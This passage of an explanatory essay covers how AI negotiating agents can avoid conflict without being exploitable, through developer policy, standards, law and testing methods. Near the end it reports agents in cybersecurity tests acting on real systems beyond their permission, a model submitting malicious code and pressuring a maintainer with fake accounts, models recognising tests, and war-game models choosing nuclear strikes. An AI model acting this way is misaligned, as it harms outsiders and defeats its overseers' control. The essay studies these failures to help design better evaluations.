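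In *Project Deal* (2026), AI agents bought and sold real belongings on behalf of 69 Anthropic employees, who each had $100 to spend. Claude interviewed each person about what they wanted to buy and sell, and agents then negotiated without human involvement. Anthropic ran four versions of the market at once. Everyone had Claude Opus 4.5 in two of them, while in the other two each person had an even chance of getting the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 instead.

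The stronger model got better results than the weaker one. It completed about two more deals per person, sold the same item for $2.68 more on average, and bought for $2.45 less, in a market where the median price was $12. But telling an agent to be aggressive made no statistically significant difference. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but they had also asked for much higher prices, and the advantage mostly disappeared once Anthropic adjusted for this. Aggressive buyers paid an estimated 56 cents more than others, which could easily be chance. With only 69 people trading with their colleagues, the experiment could have missed a modest benefit from aggressiveness.

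Customers also failed to notice the difference between the models, and gave their deals nearly identical fairness ratings. Of the 28 people who had the stronger model in one mixed market and the weaker model in the other, 11 preferred the weaker one's results. If people can't tell that their agent is losing them money, an accommodating agent will be at less of a competitive disadvantage than the objection implies. But large companies and governments keep better accounts, and they are likely to be involved in the most dangerous disputes.

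An agent's bargaining ability seems to matter more than its manner. *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) pitted models against each other as buyers and sellers, and larger models got better prices in both roles. Two weaker models, GPT-3.5 and Qwen2.5-7b, closed more deals than average but made less profit because they were eager to agree. That eagerness looks more like accommodation than the warmth in the competition does.

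Training for profit can also produce an agent that walks away more often. *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026) compared several models with a seller trained by reinforcement learning, in which a model practises and receives rewards for good results. Under unfamiliar conditions, the seller closed only 70.7 per cent of its deals, but it never sold below cost and earned the highest total reward. Walking away is often sensible for a seller with several possible buyers. In a dispute like the one between Ash and Birch, the parties can settle only with each other, so an agent with the same habit would often end up in court.

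*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) uses 2,160 supply-chain negotiations between a buyer and a supplier to separate the effects of a model's ability, its provider and its instructions. According to the paper, the shares agents obtain reflect their common instructions as well as any bias of their own, so it can be hard to tell how much of a result comes from the model. A firm could therefore undo much of a developer's work by rewriting the instructions, and a conflict-averse disposition will have little effect unless it persists when customers ask for tougher behaviour.

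### A promise to pause

Developers compete with each other directly as well as through the agents they sell, and one has already withdrawn a commitment because of this competition. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, introduced in September 2023, set out the safety measures the company would need at each level of AI capability. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the company committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put those measures in place before reaching the next level. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, replaced this pledge with what Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* calls "more flexible responses".

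Anthropic's reasoning closely resembles the competitive objection. Its new policy, quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, warns that if one developer paused alone, the least careful companies would decide how fast the field moved, and more careful ones could no longer carry out safety research. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told *Time* that unilateral commitments didn't make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

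The same could happen with restraint in disputes. Each time an accommodating Ash settles with a tough Birch, Ash falls another 20 units behind. After enough disputes, Birch's tough agent would control most of the resources, and Ash's good example would have very little effect.

However, a pause requires far more of a developer than most forms of conflict aversion do. A company that stops training could lose its whole market position, while one that stops rewarding agents for beating each other might lose nothing. The pledge's fate is therefore a better guide to promises a developer makes alone that require large sacrifices than to those that require small ones. The company's explanation is also only partial evidence of how strong the pressure was, since a company can cite competition as its reason for dropping any promise it no longer likes.

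### Changes a developer can make alone

Some changes avoid the Prisoner's Dilemma because they don't require an agent to accept less. If rivals can't see an agent's spite, removing it doesn't change what they offer the agent. A safe Pareto improvement can limit the damage when bargaining fails, and a rival has some reason to take part in it. If the competition results hold up, a warm manner may also attract customers.

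Developers may also have commercial reasons to reduce conflict. A company that hires out thousands of negotiating agents will often have them on both sides of a dispute. If Ash and Birch both use its tough agents, and the agents fight one time in ten, the two customers together lose 4 units per dispute on average. With accommodating agents on both sides, they would lose nothing. The developer therefore has a reason, which neither customer has alone, to care about their combined result. But the argument fails when Birch uses another company's agent, and a dominant developer could use it as an excuse to favour its own customers over everyone else's.

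Other forms of conflict aversion, especially conceding to threats, do put the owner at a disadvantage. A developer acting alone should be wary of them, because it may lose customers and would be transferring resources to less careful rivals.

### Accommodating only those who do the same

A developer could instead make its agent accommodating only towards agents with the same disposition. It would bargain as hard as any other agent against a tough rival. Suppose again that tough pairs fight one time in ten. Two conditional agents recognise each other, settle evenly and get 50 each. When one of them meets a tough agent, both get 48, as two tough agents would. A firm that adopts the disposition therefore loses nothing if its rivals refuse to, and gains 2 whenever a rival adopts it too.

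A conditional agent may find it difficult to tell what kind of agent it faces. If a tough agent passes as a conditional one, it gets 60 and the other agent gets 40. If it fails, it gets 48, the same as any tough agent. When all its rivals are genuine, a firm does better by faking if more than one fake in six succeeds. Checks would have to be quite reliable to prevent this, unless firms that were caught were also penalised. With a penalty of 12 for each detected fake, a firm would gain from faking only if more than 58 per cent of fakes succeeded.

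Conditional agents can also err in the other direction. If Birch is genuinely conflict-averse but Ash's agent misreads it as tough, Ash's agent will bargain hard, and Birch's agent may take this as proof that Ash is tough. The two may then fight even though both were willing to settle. Developers could reduce this danger by having agents require more evidence before changing how they treat a rival.

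Instead of building the condition into the agent, a developer could promise to adopt a disposition once its main competitors do. This would avoid the position that Anthropic said it was in. Anthropic's current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) at least separates what the company does from what it thinks everyone should do. It includes recommendations for safety across the industry and an appendix of commitments related to competitors, and both remained in version 3.4, released in July. But if every developer promises to act only after the others have, none will act. They would need to agree on a date, or one would have to take a small first step that it could reverse.

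### Shared standards and outside audits

A shared standard could solve this problem by specifying what every developer should adopt and when. It would work best if it covered traits that are hard to exploit. Developers could agree not to select agents by how badly they beat their rivals, and to have agents look for a less destructive fallback before committing to a demand. They should not agree on a minimum rate of giving in to threats, because extorters could use a published rate to calculate how profitable their threats would be.

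The same caution applies to any document in which a developer describes how its agents should behave. A developer could deter threats by saying publicly that its agent will refuse extortion, and could reassure frightened rivals by saying that the agent wishes them no harm. But publishing how much the agent would give up to avoid a war would invite someone to demand that amount. Outside auditors could check such sensitive details without publishing them.

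Auditors would need access to the model, the instructions it receives and the software around it, and they would have to check again after each update. Some of the arrangements for this may already be developing. Anthropic's policy provides for outside review of its risk reports, and covers how the company selects reviewers and what access they get. But reviewing a company's risk report is much less than certifying how its agents would act in a crisis.

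An audit helps only if failing it has consequences. Large customers could refuse to buy agents that lack a certificate, and insurers could charge more to cover such agents. This would give developers a reason to adopt the standard even if a tough agent would win slightly more for each customer. These measures would have little effect on a customer who wants an agent because it is tough, or on a military that builds its own.

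### What law can and cannot change

The law can make a firm pay for more of the damage its agent does. In the example, each fight causes 200 in damage to outsiders. If each firm in a fight had to pay half of this, two firms with tough agents would average 38 each instead of 48. Ash would then do better with an accommodating agent if Birch's agent was tough.

Making firms pay would not eliminate tough agents, because a tough agent would still get 60 from an accommodating one. If firms kept switching to whichever kind earned more, about 83 per cent would end up with tough agents, and fights would fall only from 10 to 7 per cent of disputes. Banning certain kinds of training, or fining those who use uncertified agents, would have a more direct effect.

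Compensation also works badly for catastrophes. A company can't pay more than it owns, and after a war between powerful AI systems there may be no court to make it pay. Governments would have to act before the largest disputes caused any damage, by setting requirements for agents with access to weapons, power grids or financial markets.

Voluntary policies can help prepare for such laws. GovAI notes that frameworks like Anthropic's served as a foundation for California's SB-53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act. A pledge may therefore have a lasting effect even if competition later forces the developer to weaken it. Developers that had already adopted a standard would also have a reason to support making it compulsory, since this would stop rivals from undercutting them.

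National law doesn't bind other countries, and a government is unlikely to restrain its own military systems if it thinks a rival's are tough. Governments would need an agreement that each could check, and military secrecy would make checking much harder than it is for a commercial product. Even within one country, regulators would need to know where to draw the line between an acceptable agent and a dangerous one. A law that required agents to be "conflict-averse" without saying how to measure this would mostly reward developers for describing their agents that way. Rana and Singh (2026) similarly argue in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* that, for AI systems that can evolve, the distinction between human-controlled and open settings will be hard to govern until someone turns it into measurable thresholds.

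## Testing whether an agent avoids conflict without becoming exploitable

A standard or law on conflict-averse agents needs a test that developers can't pass just by making their agents give in. An agent that surrenders to every demand never fights, so a tester who counts only fights would give it a perfect score. A tester who counts only concessions would give a perfect score to an agent that meets every demand with force. A developer could avoid both mistakes by testing an agent in this order:

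1. Record how often the agent threatens, carries out threats, escalates and gives in.
2. Repeat the measurements with different stakes and different kinds of rival.
3. Check whether the agent can tell extortion from a fair warning.
4. Let an opponent that learns from each attempt try to take as much as it can.

### Counting threats and concessions

Suppose a developer runs Ash's agent through 1,000 simulated disputes with Birch. The agent makes a threat in 200 of them, Birch refuses 50 times, and the agent carries out 40 of the refused threats. It therefore carries out a threat in only 4 per cent of disputes. But it carries out 80 per cent of the threats that Birch refuses, so if rivals refused every threat and the agent responded at the same rate, it would carry out a threat in 16 per cent of disputes. The tester should report both the 4 per cent and the 80 per cent rates.

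The give-in rate should also be calculated as a share of threats received, not of all disputes, because an extorter would care only about how often threats work. An agent that receives ten threats in 1,000 disputes and gives in to nine has conceded to a threat in under 1 per cent of disputes, but its give-in rate is 90 per cent.

Escalation is harder to count because testers have to rank actions by severity, and people may disagree about whether a cyberattack is worse than a blockade. Testers should also distinguish starting an escalation from responding to one, because an agent that never escalates first but always responds with a slightly more severe action can still end up in a war.

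### Changing the stakes and the rival

An agent that behaves well when £100,000 is at stake may not do so when a fight could destroy a country. The tester can keep the story the same and change only the threatened damage, from losing 40 of the 100 units to losing all of them, and then to severe harm to outsiders. If the agent gives in 10 per cent of the time to the smallest threat but 60 per cent of the time to the largest, extorters have a reason to threaten bigger harms.

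The rivals should include one that accepts any fair split, a fearful one, a greedy one, a spiteful one and a copy of the agent. The tester builds the rivals and so knows which is which. A good agent would reassure the fearful rival and stand firm against the greedy one. An agent that treats them identically has either failed to notice the difference or ignores it.

Some of the disputes should contain no threat. In the surrogate-goal experiment, training a model to respond differently to threats also changed its choices when nobody was threatening it.

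### Extortion or a fair warning

To test whether an agent recognises extortion, the tester can write pairs of scenarios with the same demand and the same harm. In the patent dispute, for example, Birch's licence to Ash is about to expire in one version and would otherwise continue in the other.

The tester should score how often an agent refuses extortionate demands, how often it refuses fair offers, and the gap between the two rates. An agent that refuses 90 per cent of extortionate demands and 85 per cent of fair offers is merely stubborn, and it will lose many deals that it should have taken. An agent that refuses the same share of extortionate demands but only 20 per cent of fair offers can tell the two apart.

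Cases with a disputed default, like the Cuban missile crisis, have no agreed right answer. Testers could still use them to see what the agent does when it is unsure, for example whether it asks its principal before refusing.

### An opponent that learns

The last stage tests how much an agent would lose once others had studied it, which rivals with fixed strategies can't show. An opponent practises against the agent, perhaps in 500 disputes, and keeps whatever works. It might try flattery, false deadlines, a long series of small demands or threats it doesn't intend to carry out. The tester then measures the results of 100 new disputes between the two.

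If the agent averages 49 against a fixed rival and 30 against the opponent that has practised, its exploitability is at least 19. It could be higher, because a cleverer opponent might find a weakness this one missed. The tester should also run the same opponent against an ordinary agent. If the ordinary agent loses 12, the conflict-averse disposition accounts for only 7 of the 19.

The opponent should also try to provoke the agent into a fight. An agent that resists every attempt to take its resources might still retaliate wildly after a staged insult, and someone could exploit that to start a fight between the agent and another party.

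### Reading the scores together

The tester can detect either failure only by comparing scores. The table gives invented results for four agents in the 100-unit dispute, assuming an agent splits the resource evenly whenever it settles with a fair rival.

| Agent | Fights with a fair rival | Average share against a fair rival | Average share against an adaptive opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needlessly aggressive | 30% | 44 | 42 |
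| Exploitable | 1% | 49.8 | 25 |
| Both | 25% | 45 | 25 |
| Neither | 2% | 49.6 | 46 |

An agent is needlessly aggressive if the first two columns of results show that it often fights a rival that would have settled, and gets less by doing so. Frequent fights with extorters wouldn't prove needless aggression, since the agent may have good reason to refuse. An exploitable agent shows a large drop between the last two columns, because it looks nearly perfect until an opponent studies it.

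An agent can have both failures. Kokotajlo's agents that are both bullies and cowards would be an example.

Nobody should expect an agent to avoid conflict perfectly and also be impossible to exploit. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Publications* page, Stastny and colleagues (2021) studied agents that disagree about what is fair. Agents designed to switch between standards of fairness cooperated significantly more, but some bargaining failures remained because of what they call a "fundamental tradeoff between exploitability and cooperative robustness". An agent that accepts any reasonable standard avoids more fights, but a rival can exploit this by always insisting on the standard that benefits the rival.

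A developer has to decide how much exploitation to accept in exchange for fewer fights. Suppose a fight leaves an agent 20 units worse off than an even split. Cutting its rate of fights by 10 percentage points then gains it an average of 2 units per dispute. If the change also lets rivals take 5 more units per dispute, the agent is worse off overall, although outsiders whom the fights would have harmed may still gain.

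### How many trials are enough

An agent that never carries out a threat in 20 trials may not have had enough chances to do so. If it carries out threats in 1 per cent of trials, the probability of seeing none in n independent trials is 0.99ⁿ, which falls below 5 per cent at n = 299. A tester therefore needs about 300 trials without an executed threat to conclude, with 95 per cent confidence, that the rate is below 1 per cent, and about 3,000 to conclude that it is below 0.1 per cent. If the agent carries out one threat during the test, the tester needs about 475 trials in total to conclude that the rate is below 1 per cent.

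The trials have to give the agent an opportunity to fail. If the tester wants to know how often the agent carries out its threats when rivals refuse to give in, 300 disputes in which every rival gave in provide no evidence. The trials also have to differ from one another, because 300 rewordings of one patent dispute are closer to one trial than to 300.

The conclusion also applies only to situations like those in the test. Five kinds of rival and four levels of stakes make 20 combinations, and a separate guarantee for each would take about 6,000 trials in total. Even then, an agent that passed could carry out threats in just under 1 per cent of opportunities, or almost 100 times in 10,000.

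Comparing two agents takes even more trials. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that a disposition lowers the rate of fights from 5 to 4 per cent, a tester would need roughly 6,700 disputes for the agent with the disposition and another 6,700 for the agent without it. A tester could afford to run that many simulated disputes between language models, but not that many war games with human experts.

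### Simulated wars

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes the war game mentioned earlier, in which language models ran eight countries. Each simulation covered 14 days and used copies of a single model, which chose from 27 actions that ranged from trade talks to nuclear strikes. The researchers tested five models in three scenarios, one of which began peacefully, and ran each combination ten times. They scored each action from −2 for de-escalation to 60 for nuclear escalation.

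No model's score fell by a statistically significant amount over time in any scenario. GPT-3.5 escalated most among the models with safety training, and its average score in the peaceful scenario rose from about 10 to 26. A version of GPT-4 without such training chose nuclear strikes for about 7 per cent of its actions, while the ordinary GPT-4 chose none in its 30 runs. By the calculation above, however, a model that launched a strike in 9 per cent of runs would have a more than one-in-twenty chance of launching none in 30.

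All these models are long out of date, and Rivera and colleagues presented the work as a proof of concept whose results probably depended on the prompts. The scoring method remains more useful than the findings, but a single average can hide a catastrophic act. A country that makes many peaceful moves and one nuclear strike could score lower than one that spends the fortnight building up its army.

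In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) studied three more recent models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. In each of 21 games, two models led rival nuclear powers through a crisis. Every turn, each model announced what it would do, then chose its actual move without seeing the other's choice. This let Payne measure bluffing separately from escalation. The options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war, and the models saw only descriptions of them, without numbers ranking their severity.

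Eight of the options were concessions, and no model picked any of them in about 650 choices, even when it was losing. Models sometimes reduced their aggression, but the mildest option any of them chose was a return to the starting position, which accounted for 6.9 per cent of choices. Claude Sonnet 4 used tactical nuclear weapons in 86 per cent of its games, Gemini in 79 per cent and GPT-5.2 in 64 per cent.

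Threats and strikes also did little to restrain opponents, who de-escalated only 25 per cent of the time after an action at the nuclear level. An agent that relied on nuclear threats to keep the peace would usually have failed against these opponents.

GPT-5.2's results show why testers need to vary the situation. In games with no deadline, it held back, its opponents learned that they could escalate safely, and it lost all four games against other models. In games with a deadline, it won six out of eight, and its median peak on the 1,000-point escalation scale was 900, compared with 175 without a deadline. A tester who had used only the open-ended games would have found the model exploitable and too gentle, and missed how dangerously aggressive it was in the games with a deadline. However, the deadlines came with different scenarios, so Payne couldn't fully separate the effect of time pressure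 from that of the scenario.

The absence of any concession in 21 games doesn't prove that models can't concede. Choices within a game influence one another, so it is safer to count games than turns, and this result is compatible with models conceding in up to about 13 per cent of games. The scenarios also gave the models reasons to stand firm. In some, backing down risked losing allies, and one state was described as having a risk-tolerant leader. Payne suggests that models may learn escalation more easily than surrender during training, or that they treat any concession as ruinous for their reputation. Repeating the games with no allies watching would help to show which explanation is right.

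### A benchmark of dangerous dilemmas

A benchmark can cover many more situations than a war game, though each more briefly. *GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,535 high-stakes scenarios based on six simple games, including the Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken. In one scenario, a defence minister must decide whether to accept limits on autonomous weapons while a rival makes the same choice. Claude Opus 4.5 chose to limit them, while Grok 4.1 Fast chose to accelerate.

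Across 15 models, 61 per cent of choices led to the best total result for the two sides. The models cooperated in 47 per cent of the Prisoner's Dilemmas and 77 per cent of the games of Chicken, where a clash is the worst outcome for both. Models differed widely, with Claude Opus 4.5 cooperating in 98 per cent of the Prisoner's Dilemmas and Grok 4.1 Fast in 2 per cent.

The researchers then added text to the scenarios to change the situation instead of the model. The most effective addition was a trusted mediator who privately recommends an action to each side. On average across six models, it raised the share of best outcomes by 31 percentage points, from a baseline of 62 per cent. Binding contracts added only 3 points.

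In the game of Chicken, the crash rate rose from 6 per cent to 38 per cent with contracts and 26 per cent with messages, because models often drove straight on when they were told that the other side would swerve. Rivals of an agent known to give way would also expect it to yield. Some of them would press on, and both sides would crash if the agent then failed to yield.

The benchmark is much better at detecting needless aggression than exploitability. In the main results, each model plays against itself, so a model that always cooperates gets the top score in the Prisoner's Dilemma, even though any opponent could exploit it. When Cobben and colleagues paired different models, scores fell by 6 points on average, and the most cooperative models accounted for most of the drop. This suggests that those models may be exploitable, but each game lasted only one round, so opponents had no chance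 to learn.

### The case against toy games

The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions* argues that experiments with simple games can't provide robust evidence of how advanced agents will behave in the real world. Results from simple scenarios are easy to interpret but hard to generalise from, while results from complex ones generalise better but make it difficult to separate an agent's willingness to cooperate from its general reasoning ability. Famous games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma also appear in training data, so a model may be repeating what people usually say about them.

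*GT-HARMBENCH* supports the complaint that test results depend too much on wording. Adding explicit numerical payoffs to the stories of the Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken lowered the share of best outcomes by 10.6 points on average. When the Prisoner's Dilemma had no story, only numbers, models defected about 91 per cent of the time. In another game, where players only had to pick the same option, shuffling the order of the options lowered success by 10.5 points. A developer could get a good score by choosing a favourable wording, so testers should report the worst result across many wordings along with the average.

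An agent may also cooperate because it is bad at strategy. The Cooperative AI Foundation warns that this could give false reassurance, since the agent may stop cooperating once it becomes more capable. Llama 3.2 3B, a small model, cooperated in 77 per cent of the Prisoner's Dilemmas in *GT-HARMBENCH*, compared with 9 per cent for the far more capable Gemini 3 Pro. Llama was among the models whose scores fell by 15 to 30 points once the payoffs were explicit, perhaps because it had previously failed to identify the gain from defecting. But the scores of the much stronger GPT-5 models fell by a similar amount, so lack of ability can't fully explain the drop.

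To check whether an agent is peaceful or just unable to find a profitable threat, a tester can first instruct it to win by any means. If it still can't find one, its failure to make threats under ordinary instructions isn't evidence of a peaceful disposition. The same check helps with models that seem generous in negotiations, since some of the weaker models in earlier marketplace experiments made less profit simply because they were eager to agree.

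The Cooperative AI Foundation would rather measure separate properties of agents than simulate whole disputes. These include how easily others can exploit an agent, whether it can use threats effectively, whether it keeps commitments even to its own disadvantage, and whether it is spiteful. Researchers would measure each property with many different tasks and separately study how it affects interactions between agents. To test for spite, for example, they could ask an agent to divide a budget between departments, grade a competitor's work or choose between two payment schemes, and check whether it accepts a loss to leave someone else worse off.

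This approach makes it easier to find out why an agent behaves as it does and what a developer needs to fix. But, as the Foundation acknowledges, the results may depend heavily on how researchers define the properties and whether they have missed an important one. For example, two agents that have no spite and are hard to exploit could still fight because each had locked in a demand for 60. A test of separate properties would miss this unless it included a property such as caution about early commitments.

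The Foundation accepts that simulations are useful for checking predictions. A tester could measure the properties first, use them to predict how often two agents will fight, and then simulate the disputes. If agents with low spite and low exploitability fight much more than predicted, the list of properties is incomplete.

### Models that recognise a test

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it otherwise would. Cobben and colleagues had another model check the written reasoning of ten of the models they tested for signs of this. On average, it found signs that a model had recognised the test and changed its behaviour in 0.34 per cent of cases. This is mildly reassuring, but a model can recognise a test without mentioning it in its written reasoning.

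The opposite mistake may be just as dangerous. Help Net Security's *AI agent deception moves from theory to reality in UK cyber tests* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations during cybersecurity tests. Their instructions said they had no internet access, but a setup error gave it to them. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that it had reached real systems and carried on. Claude Mythos 5 noted that it was on the live internet, but then convinced itself that it was in a simulation. Only the newest model, a research prototype, concluded that its target was real and stopped, and Anthropic thought even this model had gone too far.

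A model might behave worse in a war game than in a real crisis because it thinks nobody can get hurt. It might then behave just as badly in a real crisis that it mistakes for a game. Testers could vary how realistic a scenario looks and measure how much the agent's behaviour changes. An agent that holds back only when it thinks the victims are real could be wrong about that, so it is less safe than one that holds back in both cases.

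### Behaviour on the live internet

In August 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reported that agents had acted without permission against real people. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the agents were in a routine cybersecurity evaluation, with open internet access and some safety filters switched off. Business Standard's *AISI Finds Claude, GPT-5.6 Sol Took Unsanctioned Action in AI Test* reports that the institute ran the evaluation 122 times with seven models. In ten of those runs, agents took a total of 19 actions against real targets outside the test. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

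In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and used fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI (2026) reported in an October follow-up that the incident caused no real-world harm, but it treated the model's behaviour as an alignment failure as well as a failure of the test's security.

The maintainer was an obstacle to the agent's task, not a rival, and the evaluation didn't involve bargaining. A model could do well in every simulated dispute with Birch and still pressure a stranger during ordinary work, because the task wouldn't look like a dispute. Developers therefore need to count threats and coercion in long everyday tasks too, including tasks where a person can say no to the agent.

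The incident also shows that a small test can miss unauthorised actions. If they occur in 10 of every 122 runs, a test of ten runs would miss them about 43 per cent of the time. That figure assumes the runs are independent, which they were not in AISI's evaluation, where some agents found and reused accounts left by earlier agents.

AISI had deliberately removed some safeguards, and nearly all the actions came from one model, so ten in 122 shouldn't be treated as the rate at which deployed agents attack people. Help Net Security reports that the institute also isn't certain when the agent understood that its actions were real, though a simulation with an invented maintainer couldn't have shown that either.

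Developers can learn more by continuing to measure the agent's behaviour after release. An agent could begin with small disputes, need a person's approval before making any threat, and gain more freedom only as its record grew. Developers could see from its logs how it treats real rivals, some of whom will be trying hard to exploit it. Few of these disputes would have catastrophic stakes, so developers would still have to rely on simulations for such cases, and on how steady the agent's behaviour stayed as the stakes rose.
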